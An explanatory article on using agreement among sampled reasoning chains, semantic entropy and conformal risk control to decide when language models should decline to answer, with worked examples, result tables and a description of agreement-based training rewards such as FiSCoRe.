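# Agreement among sampled reasoning chains as a signal for when reasoning models should decline to answer

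## How agreement among reasoning chains becomes a decision to decline

Agreement among sampled reasoning chains measures how often a language model reaches the same final answer when it works through one question several times. Researchers use it to judge how far to trust that answer. If nearly all the runs produce the same answer, the system gives it to the user; if the answers vary widely, the system outputs "I don't know". The method requires only the ability to ask the model the same question more than once, without a reference answer or access to the model's internals. It is used both to filter a finished model's answers and to supply a reward during training.

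The runs differ because a language model produces text by random draws. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. Two runs on the same question can draw different tokens early on and end with different answers.

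A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later models, DeepSeek first trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards. A program checked whether the final answer matched the reference or the code ran, and whether the response followed the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on selected responses.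 "I don't know" matches no reference answer, so a model that gives this response earns no reward for a correct answer.

A reasoning chain is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, including the final answer. Abstention means declining to give an answer.

### From several chains to one number

Comparing chains predates reasoning models. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) got ordinary language models to reason by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. For each question, they sampled 40 chains and took a majority vote over the final answers. One problem asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. A single run that always took the most likely token gave 40 miles, while sampled chains set out the subtraction in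 different ways and reached the correct answer, 25. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" focused on accuracy, but it also reported that the most common answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of the chains reached it. The paper proposed treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence, which would give a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know".

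In outline the procedure has not changed much since. Someone chooses a number of chains, K, and samples them independently from the same prompt. A program then pulls the final answer out of each chain. Wang and colleagues simply took the first number after the words "The answer is". Next the program normalises the answers, so that "42", "42.0" and "42 miles" count as one, and tallies them. The answer with the largest count is the majority answer, even when its share is below one half. Agreement is the share of chains that end in it:

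agreement = (number of chains ending in the majority answer) / K

*Mirror-Consistency* (2024) calls this the most common way to turn repeated samples into a confidence score. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain by the probability the model assigned to its text, but with PaLM-540B on GSM8K this did no better than plain counting (74.1% against 74.4%), because the chains had nearly equal probabilities after correcting for length.

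The tally also yields an entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread. If p is the share of chains ending in a given answer, then

entropy = −Σ p ln p

with the sum running over the distinct answers. It is zero when all the chains agree and reaches its maximum, ln K, when no two do. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

Suppose ten chains on one question give 42 six times, 36 three times and 40 once. The majority answer is 42 and agreement is 0.6. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, against a maximum of 2.30. Unlike agreement, entropy depends on whether the other four chains favor one rival answer or scatter across several. If all four had said 36, agreement would still be 0.6 but entropy would fall to 0.67, and if they had given four different answers, entropy would rise to 1.23.

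Free-text answers are harder to count than numbers because differently worded answers, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", can mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to handle this. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group, and computes the entropy over groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They group two answers together if a language model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question. Their discrete variant replaces the token probabilities with the share of sampled answers in each group, which gives the same formula as above applied to groups of meaning. It performed about as well as the full version. In most of their experiments,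 they sampled ten answers per question.

A signal based on agreement depends partly on the program that groups matching answers, and that program can make mistakes. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, though the two dates were consistent for most purposes.

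Another signal is stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model writes beside its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which shows the model the question and its own earlier answer and asks it to pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), without explanation. This takes one short extra response, while agreement takes K full chains and roughly K times the compute. But *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites a growing body of work in which models overstate their confidence and reinforcement learning can worsen the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

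### Where the threshold comes from

A score becomes a decision when someone sets a line below which the system declines. Where the line should go depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Let a right answer earn 1 point, declining 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

and this is above zero exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L). With L = 1 the threshold is one half, with L = 3 it is three quarters, and with L = 9 it is nine tenths.

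Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state the rule from the other end. They propose that test questions should name a confidence target t, tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charge t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Setting L = t/(1 − t) and solving for t gives L/(1 + L) again. (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

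With L = 0 the threshold drops to zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats declining. Most tests of language models work this way. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They blame this scoring for much of the confident guessing in current models.

Other papers put the same trade-off on different scales. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a reward r for declining, so the model should decline when its chance of success falls below r. Adding L to each of the three earlier payoffs and dividing by 1 + L converts them to this scale, with r = L/(1 + L). *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) uses losses instead, with a loss of λ for declining. If the loss is 1 for a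 wrong answer and 0 for a right one, λ corresponds to 1/(1 + L), so a penalty of L = 3 becomes λ = 0.25.

On any scale, the threshold reflects a preference about risk, and users differ in that preference. A fixed penalty in training builds a single preference into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this objection to earlier training methods and instead trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. Agreement is more flexible than a fixed penalty because one user can apply a threshold of 0.5 and another 0.75 to the same tally of sampled chains.

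In the ten-chain example, agreement is 0.6. If L is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the system answers 42. If L is 3, the threshold is 0.75 and it declines. With ten chains, agreement is always a multiple of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.75 requires at least eight chains to agree.

Entropy is not a probability, so a value such as 0.90 nats does not translate directly into a decision to decline. Anyone who uses entropy has to find a cut-off by testing different values on questions with known answers.

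### Agreement is not yet a probability

The rule requires the probability that 42 is right, but the calculation above used the share of chains that answered 42. Treating the two as equal is a large assumption, because six chains out of ten can share an error, and the tally would then look the same as if they were right.

The share is a rough estimate even of how often the model gives an answer. If the model would answer 42 in 60% of unlimited runs, the share in a batch of ten would typically be off by about 0.15, enough to cross either threshold in the example. With 50 chains, the typical error falls to about 0.07. Sampling more chains gives a better estimate of how often the model answers 42, but it doesn't affect whether 42 is correct.

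Calibration is the property that would justify the substitution. A score is calibrated if 70% of the answers that receive a score of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is a property of a score over a set of questions, so a model's scores can be calibrated on trivia but badly miscalibrated on mathematics.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether agreement is calibrated. They sampled 50 responses per question from base models (trained only to predict text) and instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests), with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. When base models answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, agreement was close to calibrated in nearly every case, and small models did as well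 as large ones. When the models reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems, agreement was poorly calibrated.

Agreement among chains understated accuracy in some cases and overstated it in others. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On GSM8K, their majority answer was almost always right but often won by a thin margin. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder competition-style problems. With an agreement threshold of 0.75, an underconfident model would decline many questions it had right, and an overconfident model would give wrong answers when it should have declined.

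Their explanation is that pretraining calibrates a model only where it can predict, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed. A model usually cannot do that when it is about to work through a long problem. They acknowledge that the argument is partly conjecture, and they fully prove one of its three steps. The measurements do not depend on the argument, and they give good reason not to treat a reasoning model's agreement as a probability of being correct unless someone has checked it on similar questions.

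It is also unclear what the score should be a probability of. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the chance that one particular response is right from the model's expected accuracy, which is the share of its attempts that would be right if it tried the question indefinitely. One can estimate expected accuracy with the checked correctness rate, the share of a finite number of attempts that match a reference answer. In the ten-chain example, this rate is 0.6 if the true answer is 42, 0.3 if it is 36, and zero if it is 41. Agreement is 0.6 in all three cases, so it equals the checked correctness rate only when the majority answer is right.

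Yang and colleagues measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and its target, where lower is better. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and its confidence is 0.6, the gap is zero when the target is expected accuracy. The average squared gap is 0.24 when the targets are single responses, each marked 1 or 0, and all of it comes from the randomness of sampling. Two studies can therefore report quite different calibration errors for the same confidence scores if they use different targets.

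### Measuring whether a signal is any good

A score can rank answers well even if it is useless as a probability. If a model's agreement is always 0.2 too low, lowering the threshold by 0.2 gives the same decisions as an accurate score would. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5.

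In an example with five questions, the majority answer is right on three, with agreement of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and wrong on two, with agreement of 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher agreement in four of them, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. They tested chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters giving one-sentence answers, not reasoning models.

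What a user experiences depends on the threshold as well, and two further quantities describe it. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those it answers. For the same five questions, with agreement in the place of probability:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 40% |
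| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 20% | 0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Some authors report selective accuracy (one minus selective risk) or the abstention rate (one minus coverage). Davidov and colleagues trace the framework to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work on selective classification.

Either number can be misleading on its own. Davidov and colleagues stop a chain partway through when a small network predicts failure from the model's internal state. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, this raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 16% to 64% on the questions it still answered, but it answered only one in ten. Out of a hundred questions, the user gets about six right answers and four wrong ones, whereas the unfiltered model gives 16 right and 84 wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends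 on L.

### How a reward reaches the model

Everything so far treats the model as finished. Agreement can also enter training, and most of the studies that use it there rely on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question GRPO samples a group of responses from the current model and gives each a reward. It then computes an advantage for each response:

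advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in responses with a negative one. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses and a model with 7 billion parameters. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. In that case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

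Suppose 42 is correct in the ten-chain example, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right chain gets an advantage of about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.2. If nine chains had been right, the single wrong one would get −3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has this side effect of producing larger advantages for questions the model gets right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time.

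When wrong answers are penalized and the model can decline, the threshold rule also applies within a group of responses. In a group of ten, suppose four are right, three are wrong and three say "I don't know". If the penalty L is 1, the mean reward is 0.1, so declining, which earns 0, is slightly below average. If L is 3, the mean is −0.5 and declining is above average. In general, declining gets a positive advantage exactly when the accuracy of the responses that answered is below L/(1 + L). Here that accuracy is four out of seven, or 0.57, which lies between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 for the two penalties. This calculation needs a reference answer for every training question. Rewards based on agreement use the group's majority answer instead.

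Training of this kind also changes what agreement measures. After GRPO with a reward for correctness, the DeepSeekMath model's majority vote was right more often on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, but the chance that at least one of its K attempts was right did not rise. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training mainly made the model more reliable at producing right answers it could already produce. A threshold chosen before such training may therefore not suit the model afterwards.

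### Two different reasons to decline

A model may decline because it does not know the answer, or because the question as posed has no answer. Kalai and colleagues give a clear example of the first case. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model without special training in reasoning, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The question has a definite answer, so the disagreement among the dates shows that the model does not know it.

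Some questions can't be answered however much the model knows, such as one that asks how long a 180-mile trip takes without giving the speed. Abdaljalil and colleagues handle such cases by having the model list the premises it would need, mark each as supported by the question or missing, and reason only from the supported ones. If a critical premise is missing, the model gives a conditional answer or explains why an exact one is impossible. Agreement may well fail as a signal to decline on such questions, because every chain can assume the same plausible speed and arrive at the same number.

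Conversely, an ambiguous question can lower agreement even when the model could answer either version correctly, because some chains take it one way and some the other. Kalai and colleagues mention a question about "phones" where the user means landlines and the model assumes mobiles. Farquhar and colleagues say that their measure does not separate uncertainty in the question from uncertainty in the model. The distinction affects what the system should do next. A model that lacks a fact can look it up or pass the question on, but an ambiguous question has to go back to the person who asked it.

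## The case for declining when sampled chains disagree

The argument for using agreement at answering time, without retraining the model, is statistical. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so chains that go wrong tend to reach different answers.

### Why right answers can win with few votes

Suppose a model gets a word problem right in 40% of its chains, and the rest are split evenly among six wrong answers, with 10% each. The right answer falls short of half but is four times as common as any wrong one. It wins the vote outright about 70% of the time in a batch of ten chains, and more than 95% of the time in a batch of 40. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, give the general rule: as the number of chains grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so it succeeds if that answer is right, whatever its share.

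*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of chains needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. The gap here is 0.3, which requires tens of chains, while a gap of 0.05 would require hundreds.

When a model knows nothing about a question and guesses among ten answers with equal probability, some answer gets four or more votes in only about 13% of batches of ten chains. On the word problem, the right answer gets four or more votes in about 62% of batches. A system that declines when no answer gets four votes would therefore answer in most batches on the word problem and in few on the unknown question. Sampling more chains would separate the two further, because the top answer's share of the votes would settle near 0.4 on the word problem and near 0.1 on the unknown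 question.

A threshold of 0.4 is well below the 0.5 or 0.75 that a penalty for wrong answers would suggest. When errors scatter this much, an answer that 40% of the chains reach can be almost certainly right. The underconfident base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern on GSM8K.

The argument depends on two assumptions: wrong answers scatter, and the chains are close to independent. Independence is the easier one to satisfy. Separate runs from the same prompt do not influence each other, and Bay and Yearick report that dependence between attempts at the same problem is near zero. It can fail if chains share a long opening passage or if one chain can read another. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey sampling for such cases. If the correctness of any two chains has correlation ρ, then n chains estimate the model's success rate only as precisely as

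n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, ten chains are worth about five, and no number of chains is worth more than ten.

The weaker assumption is that wrong chains scatter across different answers. If most chains make the same mistake, sampling more of them only makes the wrong answer win more reliably. Li and Long (2026) report in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that wrong answers outvote right ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, for both gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is a more serious problem for voting than for declining, because a system that requires 75% agreement will decline to answer when a wrong answer wins with 30% of the chains. Declining helps as long as the winning answer clears the threshold more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

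Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, turn this condition into a formula. Let p be the accuracy of the majority answer over all questions, R the share of right majority answers that clear the threshold, and W the share of wrong ones that do. Answering only above the threshold raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(R − W) / (pR + (1 − p)W)

which is positive exactly when R exceeds W. In one of their tests, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a majority-vote accuracy of 73% on GSM8K. Their figures imply that the threshold let through about 87% of its right majority answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which brought accuracy on the answered questions to 89%.

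### When a chain itself says "I don't know"

Some chains may end in "I don't know", and designers have to decide how to count them. Committees face the same problem with members who abstain. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) points out that an abstention works like a "no" vote if the total includes abstainers, and has no effect if the total includes only those who voted.

Suppose five of ten chains give 42, one gives 36 and four decline. If the total includes the four that declined, agreement is 0.5, and a system with a threshold of 0.75 declines. If it excludes them, agreement is five out of six, or 0.83, and the system answers. Excluding them can make the score badly misleading. If nine chains decline and one gives 42, agreement is 1.

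*Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* (2017) describes a common compromise that requires enough voters to take a position and enough of those to agree. A system could require that at least six of ten chains answer and that three quarters of those give the same answer. The example passes this test, but the case of nine declining chains does not.

Keeping declining chains in the total is simpler and more cautious. It seems the better default when a chain declines because the model lacks the knowledge, since that is evidence against answering. Entropy requires a further rule, because ten chains that all end in "I don't know" have zero entropy, just like ten that all end in 42. These choices matter most for models trained to decline, for instance with TruthRL, because more of their chains will decline.

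### Tests of agreement as a signal

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the student research workshop of the ACL, a language-processing conference, tested the simplest version of this approach. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered 130 prompts five times, without being told to reason step by step. Fifty prompts came from GSM8K, 50 came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and 30 were handmade instructions, such as writing a sentence without digits. This gave 520 pairs of prompt and model.

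All five answers agreed in 421 of the pairs, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. In the 99 pairs with any disagreement, 61.6% of the majority answers were wrong. A system that answered only when all five agreed would have covered 81% of the pairs and cut its error rate from about 19% to 9.5%. It would also have withheld 38 correct answers.

With five sampled answers, every entropy threshold up to 0.5 nats amounts to requiring unanimity, because the smallest entropy above zero, for a four-to-one split, is just over 0.50 nats. This is why Arana and colleagues found identical results for every threshold in that range, and those results don't support their conclusion that the threshold needs little tuning. Allowing four-to-one splits as well raised coverage to 94% and the error rate to 16%.

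The signal was also weaker on ordinary questions than in the totals. AUROC was 0.96 on the handmade instructions, 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.66 on MMLU. On the handmade instructions, the program recorded only whether each response obeyed the rule. A system with such a checker could reject the responses that break the rule without measuring agreement.

In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) measured calibration instead. They sampled ten responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model prompted with worked examples of reasoning. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. With plain agreement as the confidence score, the error was 0.044 on the trivia set TriviaQA, 0.070 on GSM8K, 0.076 on MATH, 0.092 on MMLU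 and 0.137 on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

These gaps are fairly small. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models are poorly calibrated when they reason first, and the two mathematics results look better than that finding would suggest. But these results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters, so they show that agreement can be roughly calibrated on mathematics, not that it usually is.

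Oh and Lee's own method, Latent Self-Consistency, extends agreement to answers that a program cannot match as text. It adds six specially trained tokens to the end of each response and uses the model's internal representations of them to measure how similar the responses are. Its calibration error was close to that of plain agreement on four of the five sets but nearly twice as high on MATH (0.140). Exact matching does not work for free-text TruthfulQA answers or for code, where the method's calibration error was 0.217 and 0.170, respectively. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it lacks one of the main advantages of counting answers.

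### Agreement when the model can search

Retrieval can be another source of shared errors among chains. In retrieval-augmented reasoning, a model alternates between reasoning, writing search queries and reading the retrieved documents. If several chains retrieve the same misleading document, they may all repeat its error.

Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, try to prevent this by deliberately altering the chains. Their method, R2C, first produces one ordinary chain and its answer, then makes up to ten variants, each with one random change. The model may reword a search query, treat the documents found so far as unhelpful and search again, or check the final answer against a summary of the evidence. It then continues reasoning from the change until it reaches an answer. The confidence score is the share of variants that reach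 the original answer, which can differ from agreement if the original answer is not the most common one.

R2C was tested with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in five search systems, on 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. PopQA questions require a single fact, while the other two sets require combining several. R2C had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for agreement among ten ordinary chains. R2C's variants also retrieved more distinct documents, about 25 per question compared with 16 for the other methods, which fits the idea that ordinary chains overlap too much.

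Soudani and colleagues count an abstention decision as correct if the system answers correctly or declines a question it would have got wrong. R2C made the correct decision on 80.3% of questions, compared with 75.4% for the best competing method and 74.3% for ordinary agreement.

The systems answered only about 28% of the questions correctly on average, according to the same paper's accuracy figures, so declining every question would have been the correct decision about 72% of the time. Ordinary agreement beat that rate by only about two percentage points, and R2C beat it by eight. On MuSiQue, where accuracy was about 13%, R2C did no better than declining everything. It did do better on PopQA (79% against 63%) and HotpotQA (75% against 66%).

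### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

None of these tests shows how many errors to expect at a given threshold. Gu and colleagues address this with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses questions with known answers to limit the error rate on new ones. The method does not need access to the model's internals.

The system samples 16 chains for a question and extracts their answers. It gives each chain a quality score, which can come from a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), from another language model asked whether the reasoning is correct, or from the average log-probability of the chain's tokens. Each chain's vote is weighted by e raised to its score. In a smaller example with seven chains, if four end in 36 with a weight of 0.5 each and three end in 42 with a weight of 2 each, 42 wins by 6 to 2, a weighted share of 0.75. When all the weights are equal,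 the weighted share is the same as ordinary agreement.

The user then chooses a target α, the largest acceptable chance that the system answers and is wrong. The program runs the same procedure on n held-out questions with known answers and picks the lowest threshold at which the share of questions answered wrongly is at most

α − (1 − α)/n

With 200 held-out questions and α = 0.10, the rule allows 19 wrong answers. The limit is 19 rather than 20 because the rule counts the new question as an error in advance, which makes 20 errors out of 201, just under 10%. If the new question comes from the same source as the held-out ones, it is no more likely than any of them to be answered wrongly, so that chance is at most α.

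Gu and colleagues tested four small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and question set, they used 1,300 questions, held out 200 and averaged over 20 random splits. They included ordinary agreement as a baseline, so this is the broadest of these tests of agreement alone on reasoning models. In the table, R1-Distill is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and MATH-Hard is level 5 of MATH, the most difficult level.

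| Questions | Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Coverage and selective risk, α = 0.10 | Coverage and selective risk, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 27% | 71%, 11% | 62%, 7% |
| GSM8K | R1-Distill | 18% | 84%, 10% | 65%, 6% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-4-E4B | 10% | 97%, 9% | 79%, 5% |
| MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 71%, 13% | 58%, 8% |
| MATH | R1-Distill | 40% | 47%, 19% | 24%, 17% |
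| MATH | Gemma-4-E4B | 42% | 21%, 32% | answers nothing |
| MATH-Hard | Qwen3-8B | 46% | 50%, 16% | 39%, 10% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 24%, 31% | 13%, 28% |
| HotpotQA | Gemma-4-E4B | 28% | 33%, 17% | answers nothing |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 29% | 37%, 18% | answers nothing |

Declining when chains disagreed reduced the error rate in every row where the system answered anything. Qwen3-8B did especially well on MATH-Hard. With the stricter target, it still answered 39% of the questions and got nine in ten of those right. On HotpotQA, the system had to decline most questions, and many of its answers were still wrong.

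The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so a system that declined every question would meet any target. It does not limit the share of given answers that are wrong, as a user might assume. With Qwen3-1.7B on HotpotQA, the system answered 24% of questions and got 31% of those wrong. Those errors made up about 8% of all questions, which is within the 10% target.

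A different calculation can limit selective risk itself, which is the error rate among answered questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tries 101 thresholds on held-out questions and computes a cautious upper limit on this rate for each. It then looks for the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping the limit within the error rate the user will accept. The paper uses stated confidence, but the calculation would work equally well with agreement.

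Weighting the votes helped in some cases. With R1-Distill on GSM8K, weighting them by scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised coverage from 84% to 94% at about the same selective risk. Part of that gain presumably came from adding a second model five times as large. With Qwen3-1.7B on HotpotQA, the same reward model made the vote less accurate.

The mathematics results also call for caution because the prompt told the models not to correct themselves or backtrack, which reasoning models normally do a great deal. Without that instruction, their chains may disagree in different ways.

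### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee fails if the new questions are unlike the held-out ones. In the GSM8K example with Qwen3-1.7B, 27% of majority answers were wrong and 30% of those got past the threshold, so the system answered about 8% of all questions wrongly. If users then ask harder questions, on which 60% of majority answers are wrong, the system will answer 18% of all questions wrongly even if the threshold still stops 70% of the wrong answers. The error rate will be higher still if the model's errors also agree more often on the new questions. The votes would not reveal the change, so someone has to check new answers against known ones from time to time.

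Using the held-out questions for too many decisions can also make the reported error rate too low. If an engineer uses them to compare prompts, temperatures and numbers of chains, then reports the best combination's error rate on the same questions, some of that combination's apparent advantage will be luck. Li and Long tried this with 25 configurations of gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K. An upper limit on the error rate that should have held 95% of the time failed in 22.5% of random splits.

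To correct for this, they assign each configuration a weight before looking at the data, and then widen the limit according to the weight of the one chosen. With M equally weighted configurations, this adds ln M to a sum that the formula divides by the number of held-out questions. The resulting limit is loose. When they chose among one, three, five and nine chains per question, the error rate on fresh questions was 3.9%, while the guaranteed limit was 10.9%.

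### Why one unanimous answer can still be wrong

Even when all its conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over questions. Suppose a system gives unanimous answers to 900 routine sums and 100 trick questions, and gets 1% of the sums and 85% of the trick questions wrong. Its overall error rate is 9.4%, but a user who asks only trick questions will get a wrong answer about 85% of the time, even though every chain agrees.

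*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses how to control errors within groups of questions as well as overall. That would help with the trap questions if someone had already identified them as a group and collected examples with known answers. Even then, the result would be an average for the group and would not show whether the answer to a particular question was right.

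Unanimous errors were common in the tests, making up 40 of the 101 errors in Arana and colleagues' experiment. Some may have occurred by chance because few chains were sampled. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time will give it five times in a row in about 8% of batches, but almost never 16 times in a row. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, even 16 chains will all agree on it in 85% of batches.

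The three cases in the table where the system answers nothing show that 16 chains are not always enough. With equal votes, the strictest rule short of declining everything is to answer only when all 16 chains agree. The procedure rejected even that rule in all 20 splits, so in each split at least ten of the 200 held-out questions had a unanimous answer that was marked wrong. Some of those on HotpotQA may have been correct answers worded differently, because the marking required an exact match. No agreement threshold could have separated the rest from correct unanimous answers, because all unanimous answers have the same score.

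## The case for training models with agreement as the reward

Using agreement at answering time requires sampling several chains for every question the system receives. Training on agreement could limit this repeated sampling to the training stage. The model samples several responses to each training question, a program measures how far they agree, and training uses the result to teach the model when to decline. If this works, the deployed model can answer or decline with a single response. To do so, it has to recognize questions on which its answers would disagree, including questions it has never seen.

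### Fine-tuning on semantic entropy

An early version needed no reinforcement learning. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, answer each training question once at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more times at 1.0. They grouped the ten answers by meaning and computed the semantic entropy. They then fine-tuned the model to respond "I don't know the answer" to questions whose entropy exceeded a threshold, and to give its own low-temperature answer to the rest.

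The targets contain no reference answers. This is the main difference from R-Tuning, an earlier method that asks the model each question once and trains it to decline the ones it got wrong. Tjandra and colleagues report that, when the model answered in full sentences, their method reduced hallucination by up to 30.1% compared with R-Tuning and a variant that measures entropy over exact wording. When the model answered in a few words, the reduction was up to 8.7%. The team still used reference answers to choose among models trained at nine thresholds, keeping the one that did best on held-out questions.

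The method has two weaknesses. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero and the wrong answer becomes the training target. Each question also gets only one label, no matter how its ten answers are split.

### How FiSCoRe rewards "sure" and "unsure"

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, address the second weakness by scoring each response separately. Their method, FiSCoRe, uses GRPO. For each training question the model writes ten responses at a temperature of 1.0, each consisting of a brief answer followed by "sure" or "unsure". An "unsure" counts as declining. A small language model trained to judge entailment then groups the answers by meaning. A response earns a confidence reward of 1 in two cases:

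- its answer belongs to a group of five or more and it says "sure"
- its answer belongs to a smaller group and it says "unsure"

Otherwise the confidence reward is 0. An accuracy reward adds 1 if the answer matches the reference, and a format reward adds up to 1 for laying out the response correctly. The total is

total = 1 × confidence + 2 × format + 4 × accuracy

and the confidence and accuracy terms count only if the format is fully correct.

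Suppose the ten answers are again 42 six times, 36 three times and 40 once, all in the correct format. Four of the responses with 42 include "sure", as do two of those with 36 and the one with 40. The table gives each response's total reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets, for three possible correct answers.

| Response | Number | If 42 is correct | If 36 is correct | If 41 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
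| 42, sure | 4 | 7 (+0.95) | 3 (−0.39) | 3 (+1.00) |
| 42, unsure | 2 | 6 (+0.50) | 2 (−0.95) | 2 (−1.00) |
| 36, sure | 2 | 2 (−1.31) | 6 (+1.28) | 2 (−1.00) |
| 36, unsure | 1 | 3 (−0.86) | 7 (+1.84) | 3 (+1.00) |
| 40, sure | 1 | 2 (−1.31) | 2 (−0.95) | 2 (−1.00) |

If 42 is correct, training makes responses with 42 more likely, especially those marked "sure", and makes other answers less likely. If 36 is correct, the accuracy reward outweighs the vote, so training makes every response with 42 less likely.

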